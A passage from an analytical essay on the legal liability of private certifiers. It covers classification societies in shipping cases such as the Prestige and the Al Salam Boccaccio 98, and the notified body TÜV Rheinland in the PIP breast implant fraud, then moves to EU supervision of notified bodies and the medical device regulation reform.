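The majority's best argument applies mainly to cargo, because cargo owners can insure their goods for full value and ship them under rules that limit what they can recover. Sailors make no comparable bargain over the risk of drowning. De Bruyne notes that in a later case, *Perrett v Collins*, an English court set aside similar policy arguments when the defendant was a private flying association that inspected aircraft for the government. An English court might therefore be more willing to find a duty of care in a case like the *Nicholas H* if people had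 died.

### Buyers

NKK lost a smaller case in the United States. In 1999 the American company Otto Candies agreed to buy the *Speeder*, a Japanese passenger ferry, on condition that NKK restore its lapsed class with no repairs outstanding. NKK issued the certificate. When the ferry reached Alabama, an ABS surveyor found that bilge pumps were missing, that there was a fracture where an exhaust pipe met the hull, and that corroded fuel lines created a severe fire hazard. The repairs cost $328,096.

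In *Otto Candies, L.L.C. v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai Corporation* (2003), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held the classification society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) liable to a ship's buyer, Otto Candies, for the full cost of repairs. It was liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to guide someone in a business transaction. NKK had no contract with Otto Candies and had not sent it the certificate, but it knew about the sale and that the buyer would rely on its survey.

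The court required this actual knowledge. A society would not be liable to people merely because it could foresee that they would rely on its certificate, and the judges named sailors, passengers, cargo owners and charterers among those excluded. This limit lets a society know, before it accepts a job, whom it might have to compensate. But the rule leaves passengers unprotected even though they could not have hired their own surveyor, while it protects a company that could have.

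English law has been less favorable to buyers. *Determining the Indeterminate Class* discusses the *Morning Watch*, a motor yacht whose buyer sued Lloyd's Register over a survey and lost. According to De Bruyne, the court reasoned that classification exists mainly to protect life and property at sea, not the economic interests of people in shipping.

### Coastal states

The tanker *Prestige* suffered a structural failure in November 2002 and sank 140 miles off Spain, which suffered serious oil pollution. ABS had classed the ship since 1976. Spain sued ABS in New York in 2003. Spain accepted that classification societies should be exempt from ordinary negligence claims, but argued that ABS had been reckless, meaning that ABS had ignored an obvious and unjustifiable risk.

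Much of Spain's evidence came from ABS's own attempts at reform. Two months after the tanker *Erika* sank off France in December 1999, ABS proposed that the leading societies tighten their surveys of old tankers. A press release said they needed to do so "immediately".

| ABS's proposal | What happened to it | Why the court did not find recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect all ballast tanks every year once a ship is 15 years old | The societies adopted it for some tanks only | Even the full rule would not have covered the tank where Spain said the failure began |
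| Send two surveyors to the larger surveys | It took effect in July 2001, weeks after the last five-year survey of the *Prestige*, which had one surveyor at a time | A delay in adopting a safety rule is not reckless in itself |
| Analyse the fatigue of older ships' structures, for example by computer model | The societies did not adopt it | No society then required such a model for existing ships |

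Spain also relied on a fax that the ship's captain had allegedly sent in August 2002, warning of grave structural problems. The fax was addressed to an ABS subsidiary, and Spain could not show that it had reached ABS itself. In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the Second Circuit ruled for ABS because the evidence could not prove recklessness. Nine years into the case, the court left open the main legal question of whether a society owes coastal states any duty.

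The *Erika* litigation in France ended differently. The Italian society RINA had renewed the ship's class certificate the month before it sank, and had also certified it for Malta, its flag state. RINA claimed Malta's immunity from being sued in foreign courts. De Bruyne describes how three French courts rejected this claim. The trial court held that RINA had inspected the ship in the owner's interest. The appeal court thought that a society could in principle share a state's immunity when doing statutory work, and perhaps even class work, but that RINA had given it up by taking part in the trial. In September 2012 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, agreed that RINA had given up any immunity and largely upheld the judgment against it. A society can therefore lose a major pollution case, but the court did not decide whether one that objected in time would be immune.

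### Passengers and the claim to immunity

In February 2006, the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* caught fire on its car deck while sailing from Saudi Arabia to Egypt and sank in the Red Sea. More than 1,000 people died. The classification society RINA had classed the ship and certified it on Panama's behalf, and survivors and victims' relatives sued RINA in its home city, Genoa.

RINA replied that it had acted for Panama and shared that country's immunity. The ship's owners had chosen and paid RINA, as the shipping law blog IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020) pointed out. The Genoa court nevertheless accepted the defence in 2012 for the work RINA had done after the ship took Panama's flag, according to a judgment by the Italian Supreme Court of Cassation (2020). In 2018 the Genoa court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) for guidance.

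In *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), the CJEU held that acting on a state's behalf, even for a public purpose, does not give a private company the state's immunity. Immunity depends on whether the company uses powers that private parties do not normally have. Under a commercial contract with the shipowner, RINA was paid to check the ship against requirements that Panama's authorities chose and interpreted. A ship that loses its certificate has to stay in port because the law requires it, not because the classification society has the power to detain it. The CJEU left the final finding on these facts to the Genoa court.

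The court also cited the EU directive on ship inspection, whose preamble describes immunity as a right of states that they cannot delegate. The directive did not apply to Panama, but the court treated it as evidence of how EU lawmakers understood immunity. Italy's Supreme Court then allowed the families to sue in Italy, as Lloyd's List reported in *Compensation claim against Rina can be heard, Italian Supreme Court rules*.

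The CJEU's reasoning fits poorly with the earlier cases. In London, NKK's work for the public good counted against holding it liable, while the CJEU focused on the commercial contract. In New York, a Bahamian law gave ABS immunity for its statutory certificates. A society's liability may therefore depend on where the victims sue and which country's law the court applies.

The families still had to prove fault. *Negligenze del Rina. La perizia inguaia la multinazionale* (Preve, 2026) reports that three court-appointed experts found "negligent and incorrect checks and improperly issued navigation certificates". The experts did not blame RINA for the capsizing or for the failure to rescue people, but in their view its negligence had allowed a dangerous style of management with a weak safety culture to develop on the ship.

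In October 2026 the Genoa court ordered RINA to pay the victims' relatives more than €60 million (Zazoom, *Naufragio traghetto Boccaccio il tribunale di Genova condanna il Rina a risarcire*, 2026). The award averages about €57,000 per death if it covers all 1,071 deaths reported in Zazoom's *Naufragio la sentenza anti Sharia Stessi risarcimenti a donne e uomini* (2026); other sources put the death toll at 1,097. *Disastro traghetto Boccaccio, non risarcite 1.097 vittime* (Moizo and Sansa, 2026) reports that RINA had still not paid in late November. The judgment is from a court of first instance, so it is too early to treat it as settled law, but it is a rare case of a court ordering a society to compensate the families of people who died on a ship it had certified.

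### Flag states and the EU's caps

A victim may sue the flag state instead of the society. If an EU member state has to pay damages, the directive lets it recover the society's share. But the directive also permits caps on that recovery as low as €4 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage, which can leave the state paying most of the damages.

Suppose a court orders a state to pay €100 million for property damaged by an oil spill, and the society's ordinary negligence caused all the damage. If the state had agreed to the lowest permitted cap, the society would pay €2 million and taxpayers would pay the other €98 million. If a court found gross negligence instead, the society would owe the whole sum.

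Liability depends heavily on the category of fault, but De Bruyne notes that the directive defines neither "gross negligence" nor "reckless". It even lets states cap liability for reckless acts, although many lawyers would consider recklessness at least as serious as gross negligence.

These caps apply between the society and the state, so they don't give victims a claim or limit one they already have. They also have no effect if the state is not liable. In a Dutch case that De Bruyne describes, a society certified a vessel, the *Linda*, for the government. A year later the vessel, whose bottom was badly corroded, capsized and damaged a dredging installation. The installation's owner sued both the society and the state. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected both claims because the safety rules existed to protect the public, not the owner's individual economic interests.

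International conventions let shipowners limit their liability to all claimants, but *Classification Societies and Limitation of Liability* notes that no convention does the same for classification societies. An international working group set up in 1992 to study the societies' position decided not to examine limitation of liability.

### Would wider liability make ships safer?

De Bruyne argues that liability would make classification societies more careful, because a society that expects to pay for its mistakes has more reason to avoid them. Suppose a second surveyor costs $5,000 and reduces the chance of a $200 million oil spill by 1 in 10,000. The second surveyor prevents $20,000 of expected damage, so the expense is worthwhile. A society liable for the whole spill would gain by sending one. If its liability were capped at $2 million, it would save only $200 in expected damages and would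 need some other reason to send one.

A classification society's fee does not have to match its largest possible loss, any more than a fire insurance premium has to match the price of a house. Opponents of such liability argue that fees are far too small to support it, and the Second Circuit said that the industry could not survive it. But if one job in 10,000 led to a judgment the size of the *Sundancer* claim, the average cost would be $26,400 per job, or about a third of ABS's fee. Owners would notice the increase, but most could probably afford it.

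A single enormous judgment is a more serious danger, because a society may be unable to insure against it. The Genoa award equals about an eighth of RINA's annual turnover, which La Repubblica (2022) put at half a billion. A large tanker spill could cost several times as much. This is a good reason for a cap, though not for one as low as €2 million.

Both the House of Lords and the Fifth Circuit worried that societies would avoid old or damaged ships, which most need an expert survey. Refusing to certify an unsafe ship is part of a society's job, but if a careful society refuses even to examine the ship, the owner may turn to a less careful one.

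The Fifth Circuit also feared that owners would feel less responsible for their ships if societies shared the blame. But owners already escape much of the cost of a loss. The owners of the *Nicholas H*, for example, paid for about a twelfth of the lost cargo. Making the society liable would not necessarily reduce what the owner owes, and it would give a second party a reason to prevent losses. Lord Steyn expected societies to make owners reimburse them for any damages, which would reduce that benefit.

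The case for liability is strongest when people are killed or injured. Cargo owners can insure their goods and buyers can commission their own surveys, but crews and passengers can do little to protect themselves against a careless surveyor.

### Evidence from the societies' behaviour

Most of the evidence on whether liability makes people more careful comes from other fields. De Bruyne cites a study by Zabinski and Black, which found that preventable harm to hospital patients rose in US states after they capped damages for medical malpractice. Other studies have found weaker effects or none, particularly for individuals. A classification society is more like a hospital than a careless driver, because it can calculate risks and change its procedures. But patients have a much more direct relationship with the hospital they sue than most shipwreck victims have with a classification society.

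ABS's proposals after the *Erika* sank show that societies can react quickly to a disaster. They came eight years before the first French judgment against RINA, so a court award cannot explain them, but fear of future lawsuits, public anger and the threat of new laws may have played a part. ABS also announced a systematic review of its records on 900 ships over 20 years old but never carried it out in any meaningful way. When other societies hesitated over its proposed rules, ABS did not adopt any of them alone. A society that did so would have risked losing owners of old tankers to its competitors.

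Spain's lawsuit may also have discouraged societies from speaking openly about weaknesses in their surveys. Spain's lawyers used ABS's reform proposals, press release and internal list of problem ships as evidence against ABS. The court was not persuaded, but a cautious legal department might still advise a society to say less about such problems.

Individuals can face consequences too. A Greek judge found the technical director of the Hellenic Register of Shipping guilty of negligence over the bulk carrier *Iron Antonis*, which sank in 1994 with all 24 crew, according to an article on Mondaq. A personal conviction may worry a manager more than a damages award that an insurer pays. Delay probably weakens deterrence too. The Genoa award came more than 20 years after the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank, and by then many of the people who had surveyed the ship or managed its certification had probably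 left their jobs.

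## The PIP breast implants and the liability of notified bodies

Like classification societies, notified bodies have been sued by people with whom they had no contract. Most of the law on their liability comes from cases about one fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with a silicone gel that it had not declared to its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland. PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, so thousands of women have sought compensation from TÜV instead.

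### How the fraud worked

TÜV approved PIP's quality management system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, and PIP then had to submit its design for examination as well. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified the design 19 days later. The design file specified a gel from the American company NuSil.

By then PIP had been using a different gel for more than a year. A criminal investigation dated the switch to October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The new gel was industrial-grade silicone, which Hielard and Taix (2018), reporting for the news agency AFP, described as cheaper and more dangerous than the medical grade. PIP seems to have used it in only some of its implants, so a woman could not tell from the brand alone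 which gel hers contained.

Auditors, many of them from TÜV's French subsidiary, visited the factory about once a year, though not in 2005. They looked at purchase orders, questioned staff and followed samples of batches through production, but they did not test the implants. The German courts counted eight visits between 1998 and 2008. TÜV had announced all of them in advance, which gave PIP's employees time to hide the containers of unauthorised gel. PIP also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computer records.

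However, PIP did not falsify its records of the NuSil gel, which showed purchases falling sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. If an implant holds 300 grams of gel, PIP would have needed about six tonnes. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November and did not follow up on the missing gel.

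The French health products agency inspected the factory in March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* puts the number of women with PIP implants at up to 400,000, in as many as 65 countries.

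PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence in December 2013 for deceiving the women and defrauding TÜV, the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. An appeal court upheld the convictions of PIP's managers in 2016, and they became final in 2018. The criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud, but this did not settle whether TÜV had also been negligent.

### Schmitt and the duty to act on warning signs

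Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud by checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that certification existed to meet the conditions for selling a product, not to protect patients. It also found announced visits sufficient as long as TÜV had no reason for suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, then asked the CJEU what EU law required.

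The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on notified bodies' duties under the directive that preceded the MDR in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually known as *Schmitt*. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. The directive allowed all of these things, and several parties argued that whether to do them was entirely up to the notified body.

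The CJEU held that the notified body's discretion had limits. The directive required the body to suspend or withdraw a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements, and this duty would mean little if the body could ignore signs that the manufacturer no longer did. Once the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to establish whether the certificate could remain valid.

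The CJEU held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that this purpose alone does not give patients a right to damages. The directive did not set out when a notified body would be liable, so liability depends on national law. National courts must treat these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and must not make them practically impossible to win.

A duty to act on evidence without a duty to look for it gives notified bodies a reason not to look. A notified body that asks for purchase records may find a warning sign, but a court can later hold it liable if it misses one. A body that reads only the procedures manual runs less of that risk. The CJEU required "all due diligence", which should rule out the laziest audits, but it left open how much a notified body must read when nothing seems wrong.

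### The German rulings

Schmitt lost her own case at the Bundesgerichtshof in June 2017 (*VII ZR 36/14*). Her appeal was on a point of law, and the lower court had already found no grounds for suspicion that should have made TÜV act.

The law moved in patients' favour three years later, in a different case against TÜV. A court in Nuremberg had rejected the claim in 2018, but the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020) overturned that judgment and sent the case back for a new hearing. It held that the German rules on notified bodies for class III devices exist to protect other people, including the patients who receive the devices. Under the German Civil Code, someone who breaches such a rule can owe damages to those it protects. A claimant can therefore seek damages from a notified body in Germany, but still has to prove that the body breached its duties.

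### The French rulings

French courts have changed direction several times.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable and must make provisional payments of about €3,000 each to some 1,700 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence court of appeal | TÜV was not at fault |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | In a second group of cases, TÜV is liable and must pay €3,000 to each of about 20,000 women |
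| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | The 2015 ruling is annulled and the Paris court of appeal must rehear the case |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence court of appeal | TÜV is liable to 13,456 women in the second group; the claims of 6,205 others are inadmissible |
| May 2021 | Paris court of appeal | TÜV is liable for the period from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV was at fault, but the Lyon court of appeal must reconsider other parts of the rulings |

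After the first judgment, TÜV paid the 1,700 women a total of €5.8 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. When TÜV won in 2015, the women technically had to repay the money, although TÜV had not decided whether to ask for it. By then, a civil court in Paris had also found TÜV's fault unproven. TÜV stressed that the Paris ruling was the first French decision on the merits by professional judges, since the judges in commercial courts are business people.

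The women in the second group came from 14 countries, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. Almost a third of the women before the appeal court lost because their documents did not show that their implants were the model TÜV had certified. To win, a patient therefore needs good records of an operation that may have taken place a decade earlier, in a clinic that may have closed.

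In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence reached the opposite conclusion from its 2015 decision. It held that notified bodies had a duty of vigilance, which was stronger for products with suspected risks, such as breast implants. The court found that TÜV should have checked where PIP's raw materials came from by comparing its gel purchases with its output. The discrepancy would have called for surprise visits, which would have exposed the hidden gel.

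The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found fault, but only for a limited period. It awarded women €3,000 or €6,000, depending on when they had joined the case and what they had asked for. The payments covered anxiety about living with implants that might rupture and distress at learning that the fraud had been committed with no regard for their health. Compensation for physical injury requires individual medical assessments.

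In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in both cases. It also found that each appeal court had contradicted itself about when TÜV's liability began. The Aix court had made TÜV liable from April 2001, although PIP did not start using the unauthorised gel until late 2002. The Paris court had made TÜV liable only from September 2006, although it accepted that the gel purchases were already a warning sign in 2004. The Cour de cassation annulled the Paris court's date only for a distributor that had challenged it. In the Aix case it let the findings of fault stand but annulled the rest, including the compensation.

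The Cour de cassation also annulled a ruling by the Versailles court of appeal against more than 200 women in Sweden, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. It sent all these questions to the Lyon court of appeal, whose judgments can in turn be appealed to the Cour de cassation. TÜV Rheinland's statement that day, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), reported the annulments but left out the finding of fault.

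Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that the Cour de cassation took the same position in two more judgments in 2024. A certifier can be liable for failing to make surprise visits, or visits in response to specific facts, that could have revealed a defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still describes French law this way.

Liability under French law also extends to harm outside Europe. TÜV argued that the CE mark exists to let products circulate within the European market, so it could not have caused harm in Colombia or Venezuela. The Cour de cassation rejected this argument in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) because people elsewhere also trust the mark. Health authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico acted against PIP's implants after the French alert, so withdrawing the certificate earlier would probably have stopped sales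 there too.

### Why the same fraud led to different results

The explanation is partly legal. The German appeal court in Schmitt's case held that neither TÜV's contract with PIP nor its role as a notified body was meant to protect patients. French law has a broader rule that anyone whose fault harms another person must pay for the damage. It also lets someone outside a contract rely on a breach that harmed them. French judges could therefore concentrate on whether TÜV had been careless. The German ruling of 2020 removed much of this difference.

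The courts also worked from different facts. According to the German courts, TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French judges had evidence from the criminal investigation, in which auditors said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. This difference matters a great deal under *Schmitt*. The purchase records were evidence of a serious anomaly, so TÜV had to act if it saw them, but they could not have alerted it to a problem if it did not.

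The Aix court's stronger duty of vigilance required TÜV to compare purchases with output in any case, so it would not have rewarded certifiers for failing to look. The Cour de cassation upheld the result on narrower grounds, because TÜV's auditors accepted that they had checked the purchasing records. It is therefore uncertain how French courts would treat a notified body that had never opened those records.

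### Could an ordinary audit have caught it?

TÜV has consistently argued that it could not have detected PIP's fraud within the limits of its role. It was supposed to verify PIP's procedures, not test finished implants, and PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about a gel it was not using. There was also little sign of a problem in the implants. TÜV cited a French government report that put the rupture rate at about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, similar to other manufacturers' rates, with an increase only in late 2009.

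TÜV also argued that comparing purchases with production was harder than it sounds. PIP bought seven other NuSil gels and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the right orders, work out how much gel the relevant implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This is a reasonable defence for missing a small shortfall, but much less convincing for missing a year with no purchases, especially when purchases had been falling since 2002. The gel was also the implants' main material, so an auditor who could check only one supply had good reason to choose it.

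Critics of the system can reply that the audits made it easy for a dishonest manufacturer to cheat. The company knew when the auditors were coming, chose much of what they saw and had no reason to expect a laboratory test. An audit of procedures is better at finding an honest company's mistakes than at detecting fraud. TÜV's auditors found recurring problems with how PIP sterilised implants and handled complaints, and TÜV maintained that PIP had corrected each one. The French judges thought that so many problems should have made the auditors suspicious of the whole factory.

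The rules do not fully explain the failure, though, because they already allowed surprise visits and product tests. The failure looks more like capture. TÜV had a commercial reason not to use these powers, since a client who disliked surprise visits could move to a rival. The Cour de cassation also accepted findings that the French subsidiary had grown closer to PIP over the years. The subsidiary managed the commercial relationship and set TÜV's fee, while its auditors played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certification.

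The French judges had no doubt that a surprise visit would have uncovered the gel, because PIP's staff hid it only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV objected that a surprise audit is not a police search. The judges were probably right about the first such visit, but if surprise visits had been routine, PIP might have kept the gel somewhere else all year. It could also have falsified its NuSil orders. An auditor who asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have been harder to fool, and the Cour de cassation noted that this check would have confirmed the substitution.

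TÜV's defence therefore explains why its auditors missed the hidden gel, but not why they missed the missing purchases. The fraud was well designed to get past an announced visit, but the clearest evidence of it was in records the auditors had looked at. The MDR's surprise audits and checks of materials against output are meant to address both weaknesses.

### What insurance covers

Like the MDR, the older directive generally required notified bodies to have liability insurance, but it gave no further detail. The CJEU held in *Schmitt* that this duty to insure did not entitle patients to compensation. Liability insurance generally pays when the insured company is legally responsible, so it does little for a patient who cannot prove this in court.

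The amount of cover matters too, because one faulty certificate can lead to thousands of claims. Suppose a notified body's policy paid at most €10 million for all claims arising from one certificate. Provisional payments of €3,000 to each of the 13,456 women in the Aix case would come to about €40 million, so the policy would cover only about a quarter of them. The notified body would have to pay the rest, along with any compensation for physical injuries. Since the MDR sets no minimum sum, a body could choose too low a limit and discover the mistake only after a disaster.

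PIP's insurance shows how a policy's terms can exclude victims. Its insurer, Allianz, asked a French court to annul the contracts. An appeal court held that Allianz had to cover 29 patients but rejected the claims of two who had surgery in Italy and Canada, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The policy covered only harm in France and its overseas territories. Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz* that the CJEU ruled in 2020 that this limit did not indirectly discriminate by nationality. PIP could sell its implants throughout the EU without having to insure against harm in every member state. Women who had surgery outside France therefore had even more reason to pursue TÜV.

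Final awards are much larger than the provisional ones. In February 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women received that average, the total would be about €223 million, slightly less than TÜV Rheinland's reported operating profit of €242 million for 2025. The 13 women may have had worse injuries than most, so the real total could be lower.

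A lawyer for the victims suggested a far larger figure in 2018. Compensating 400,000 women at €15,000 each would cost €6 billion, or about 25 years of TÜV's operating profit at the 2025 level. Most of these women have not sued, and many could not prove their claims, so TÜV is unlikely to pay close to this much. But few notified bodies belong to a group as large as TÜV, which has annual revenue of nearly €3 billion. A smaller one could go bankrupt after a few thousand successful claims, leaving patients to share whatever its insurance paid.

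## Competence and capacity

Liability can make a certifier more careful, but a careful reviewer who knows little about hip implants may still miss a dangerous one. Private certification therefore requires certifiers who can judge the product and a state with enough expertise to assess their work. After the PIP fraud, European authorities examined notified bodies and the national authorities that supervise them, and found weaknesses in both.

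### The joint assessments

In February 2012 the European Commission and the member states agreed to tighten controls without waiting for new legislation. Each state began by re-examining its own notified bodies. By the end of the year, nearly all the countries whose bodies certified high-risk devices had confirmed those bodies' designations, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). At least eight of these countries had demanded corrections or restricted what a body could certify.

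From early 2013, the national designating authorities assessed the bodies again, in teams with experts from other countries' authorities and from the Commission's audit service. The scheme was voluntary, but by May 2014 the teams had assessed at least one body in 22 of the 23 countries that had any. The teams found between 5 and 20 failures to meet the requirements in every assessment. In about half the countries, some of these failures were major.

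The most common problems largely concerned competence. Notified bodies could not properly document their staff's qualifications, did not examine manufacturers' clinical evidence thoroughly enough, and had weaknesses in how they sampled the files of medium-risk devices. The teams also found that only 5 of the first 22 bodies had ever made an unannounced audit. This had less to do with competence, because 14 of the other 17 had written the right to make such audits into their contracts or certificates but had not used it.

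In serious cases, the authorities suspended a body, restricted its work or made it re-examine every certificate it had issued. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, reported that at least five of the first twelve bodies assessed had received sanctions. By mid-2014, one body had lost its designation completely because of a joint assessment. Several others stopped certifying devices during 2013 before anyone had announced an assessment of them. Some probably expected to fail, though a small certifier might also have left because the work no longer paid.

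In September 2013 the European Commission made joint assessments compulsory before any new or renewed designation and set clearer requirements for staff knowledge and experience. One of the first five of these assessments led to the rejection of a new applicant. The Commission later concluded that the assessments had made authorities across Europe interpret the requirements more consistently, but it was judging its own scheme, and more consistent interpretation does not necessarily improve safety. Still, the number of problems the assessment teams found suggests that national supervision alone had been too weak.

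### Fewer certifiers and longer queues

The MDR kept the joint assessments and added the stricter rules on staff and independence. Existing notified bodies had to apply for a new designation. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that this took an average of 1,041 days, or nearly three years, although the most recent applicants needed 745. Most of the shortcomings that assessors found concerned the applicants' procedures and resources. The two slowest steps took a median of 245 and 197 days, and the applicant and its national authority handled both without the joint team, so some of the delay came from the states.

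Stricter licensing reduces capacity because fewer certifiers qualify and each review takes longer. Suppose 40 bodies each review 50 product files a year, which just meets the demand for 2,000 reviews. If half of them lose their licences and a proper review takes one and a half times as long, the remaining 20 can review only about 667 files a year. After three years, about 4,000 files are waiting, which is six years' work for those 20 bodies. New bodies could help, but licensing them would take almost three years at the MDR's average pace.

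The MDR also required new certificates for devices already on the market, so demand rose just as capacity fell. There were 18 designated bodies in 2020. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys notified bodies for the Commission, counted 39 in April 2023 and 53 in March 2026. Fifty-two of the latter could certify medical devices and 19 could certify in-vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood.

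| Date | MDR applications received so far | MDR certificates issued so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference between the two columns overstates the queue. About 9,700 of the applications by February 2026 were for changes to existing certificates, and the totals include applications that manufacturers withdrew or that bodies refused. Some bodies also changed how they count. Even so, bodies have clearly come closer to keeping up with applications. In the first 20 months, they issued fewer than 1,800 certificates and received almost 6,300 applications. In the last two years, they issued about 11,000 and received about 12,500.

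Certification remains slow. In the 2026 survey, 62% of bodies typically took 13 to 18 months to certify a quality management system alone. When they also had to certify a product, 51% took 13 to 18 months and 41% took longer. These times exclude the wait between the manufacturer's application and the signed contract, which was more than two months in about a third of cases.

The European Commission found that notified bodies and manufacturers each account for about half of this time. If a certificate takes 18 months, the body's share is about 270 days, well over the 170 days that the new time limits will allow from 2027. Manufacturers could save time by submitting better files. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that at most half of the submissions they received were complete.

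There are also shortages of particular skills, which the total number of certifiers doesn't show. Notified bodies have obtained 92% of the device categories they applied for, but few are licensed for some highly complex devices, such as active implants (those with a power source, like pacemakers). A body that wants to add a category must repeat the whole designation procedure, and only three of nine such requests had succeeded by the time of the Commission's evaluation. The most common reason bodies refuse a manufacturer's application is that the device falls outside their licence.

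Official figures on cost are less complete than those on time. Most notified bodies do not follow the standard template when they publish their fees, so manufacturers struggle to compare prices. Notified bodies use more than 1,500 full-time posts, over 30% of their staff, for administration and support. The Commission's evaluation concluded that the costs of complying with the new rules were high and often out of proportion to the risk, particularly for small companies.

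### The pressure to relax the rules

If certifiers cannot finish before a deadline, lawmakers can either take devices without new certificates off the market, which may leave hospitals without equipment they need, or postpone the deadline. The EU had already delayed the MDR by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it gave manufacturers of existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to get new certificates if they met certain conditions. For in-vitro diagnostics, the last deadline is now the end of 2029.

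The notified bodies' association Team-NB (2023) welcomed the extension, saying that the earlier deadlines had threatened to cause a severe shortage of devices. It was confident that its members could finish in the extra time but complained that many manufacturers were still applying late. It also pointed out that constant training used up a lot of the bodies' capacity. Staff can't review files while they are being trained, so training lengthens the queue in the short run, even though it improves their skills.

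The extensions probably prevented shortages, but they kept the old certificates in use. A high-risk implant that a notified body approved under the weaker rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027, more than ten years after the EU adopted the MDR to replace those rules. More lenient licensing of notified bodies would have moved devices to new certificates sooner, but bodies without the necessary expertise would have issued some of those certificates.

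Extra time did not end the complaints about cost and complexity, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the MDR. Besides removing the five-year limit on certificates, the proposal would make these changes:

| Area | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies' role | Less involvement in assessing low-to-medium and medium-to-high risk devices (classes IIa and IIb) |
| Risk classes | A lower class for some products, including some software and reusable surgical instruments |
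| Evidence | More kinds of data would count as clinical evidence, and more manufacturers could rely on non-clinical data alone |
| Rare conditions and breakthroughs | Faster reviews and advice from expert panels |
| Supervision | Experts from the Commission and other member states would help to monitor notified bodies |

The Commission estimates that the reform would save more than €3 billion a year, a little under 2% of the European medical technology market. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the reform was urgent and had no viable alternatives.

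There is a good case for some of these changes. If certifying a device for a rare disease costs more than the manufacturer can earn from it, the manufacturer may stop selling it, and strict rules don't help patients who can't get the device. The Commission's evaluation found that manufacturers had withdrawn some devices for small groups of patients, but it could not determine how many devices had disappeared overall because the EU still lacks a complete register of those on the market.

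The shortage of certifiers is a weaker argument for the reform than it would have been in 2022. The same evaluation found that capacity for medical devices was now comparable to capacity under the old rules, and that the industry no longer saw it as a main problem. The case for fewer checks therefore depends mostly on whether those checks are worth their cost, and there is little evidence on that. The Commission notes that no major safety scandal has occurred under the new rules. But PIP sold implants with the wrong gel for more than seven years before anyone stopped it, and many devices have yet to go through the new assessments.

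The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states have their own position. In *Medizinprodukte*, its response to that position, TÜV-Verband, which represents German certifiers, welcomed progress on the reform but warned that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. Its members earn money from those checks, but they also know better than most what the checks find.

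### The *El Faro* and the Coast Guard's lost skills

The *El Faro*, a 40-year-old American cargo ship, sank near the Bahamas on 1 October 2015 during Hurricane Joaquin, killing all 33 people on board. *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the U.S. Coast Guard commandant's response to his investigators' report, found that the main cause was the captain's decision to sail close to the hurricane. The ship's operator shared the blame. A former manager told the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that the company had deliberately stopped helping captains plan for heavy weather.

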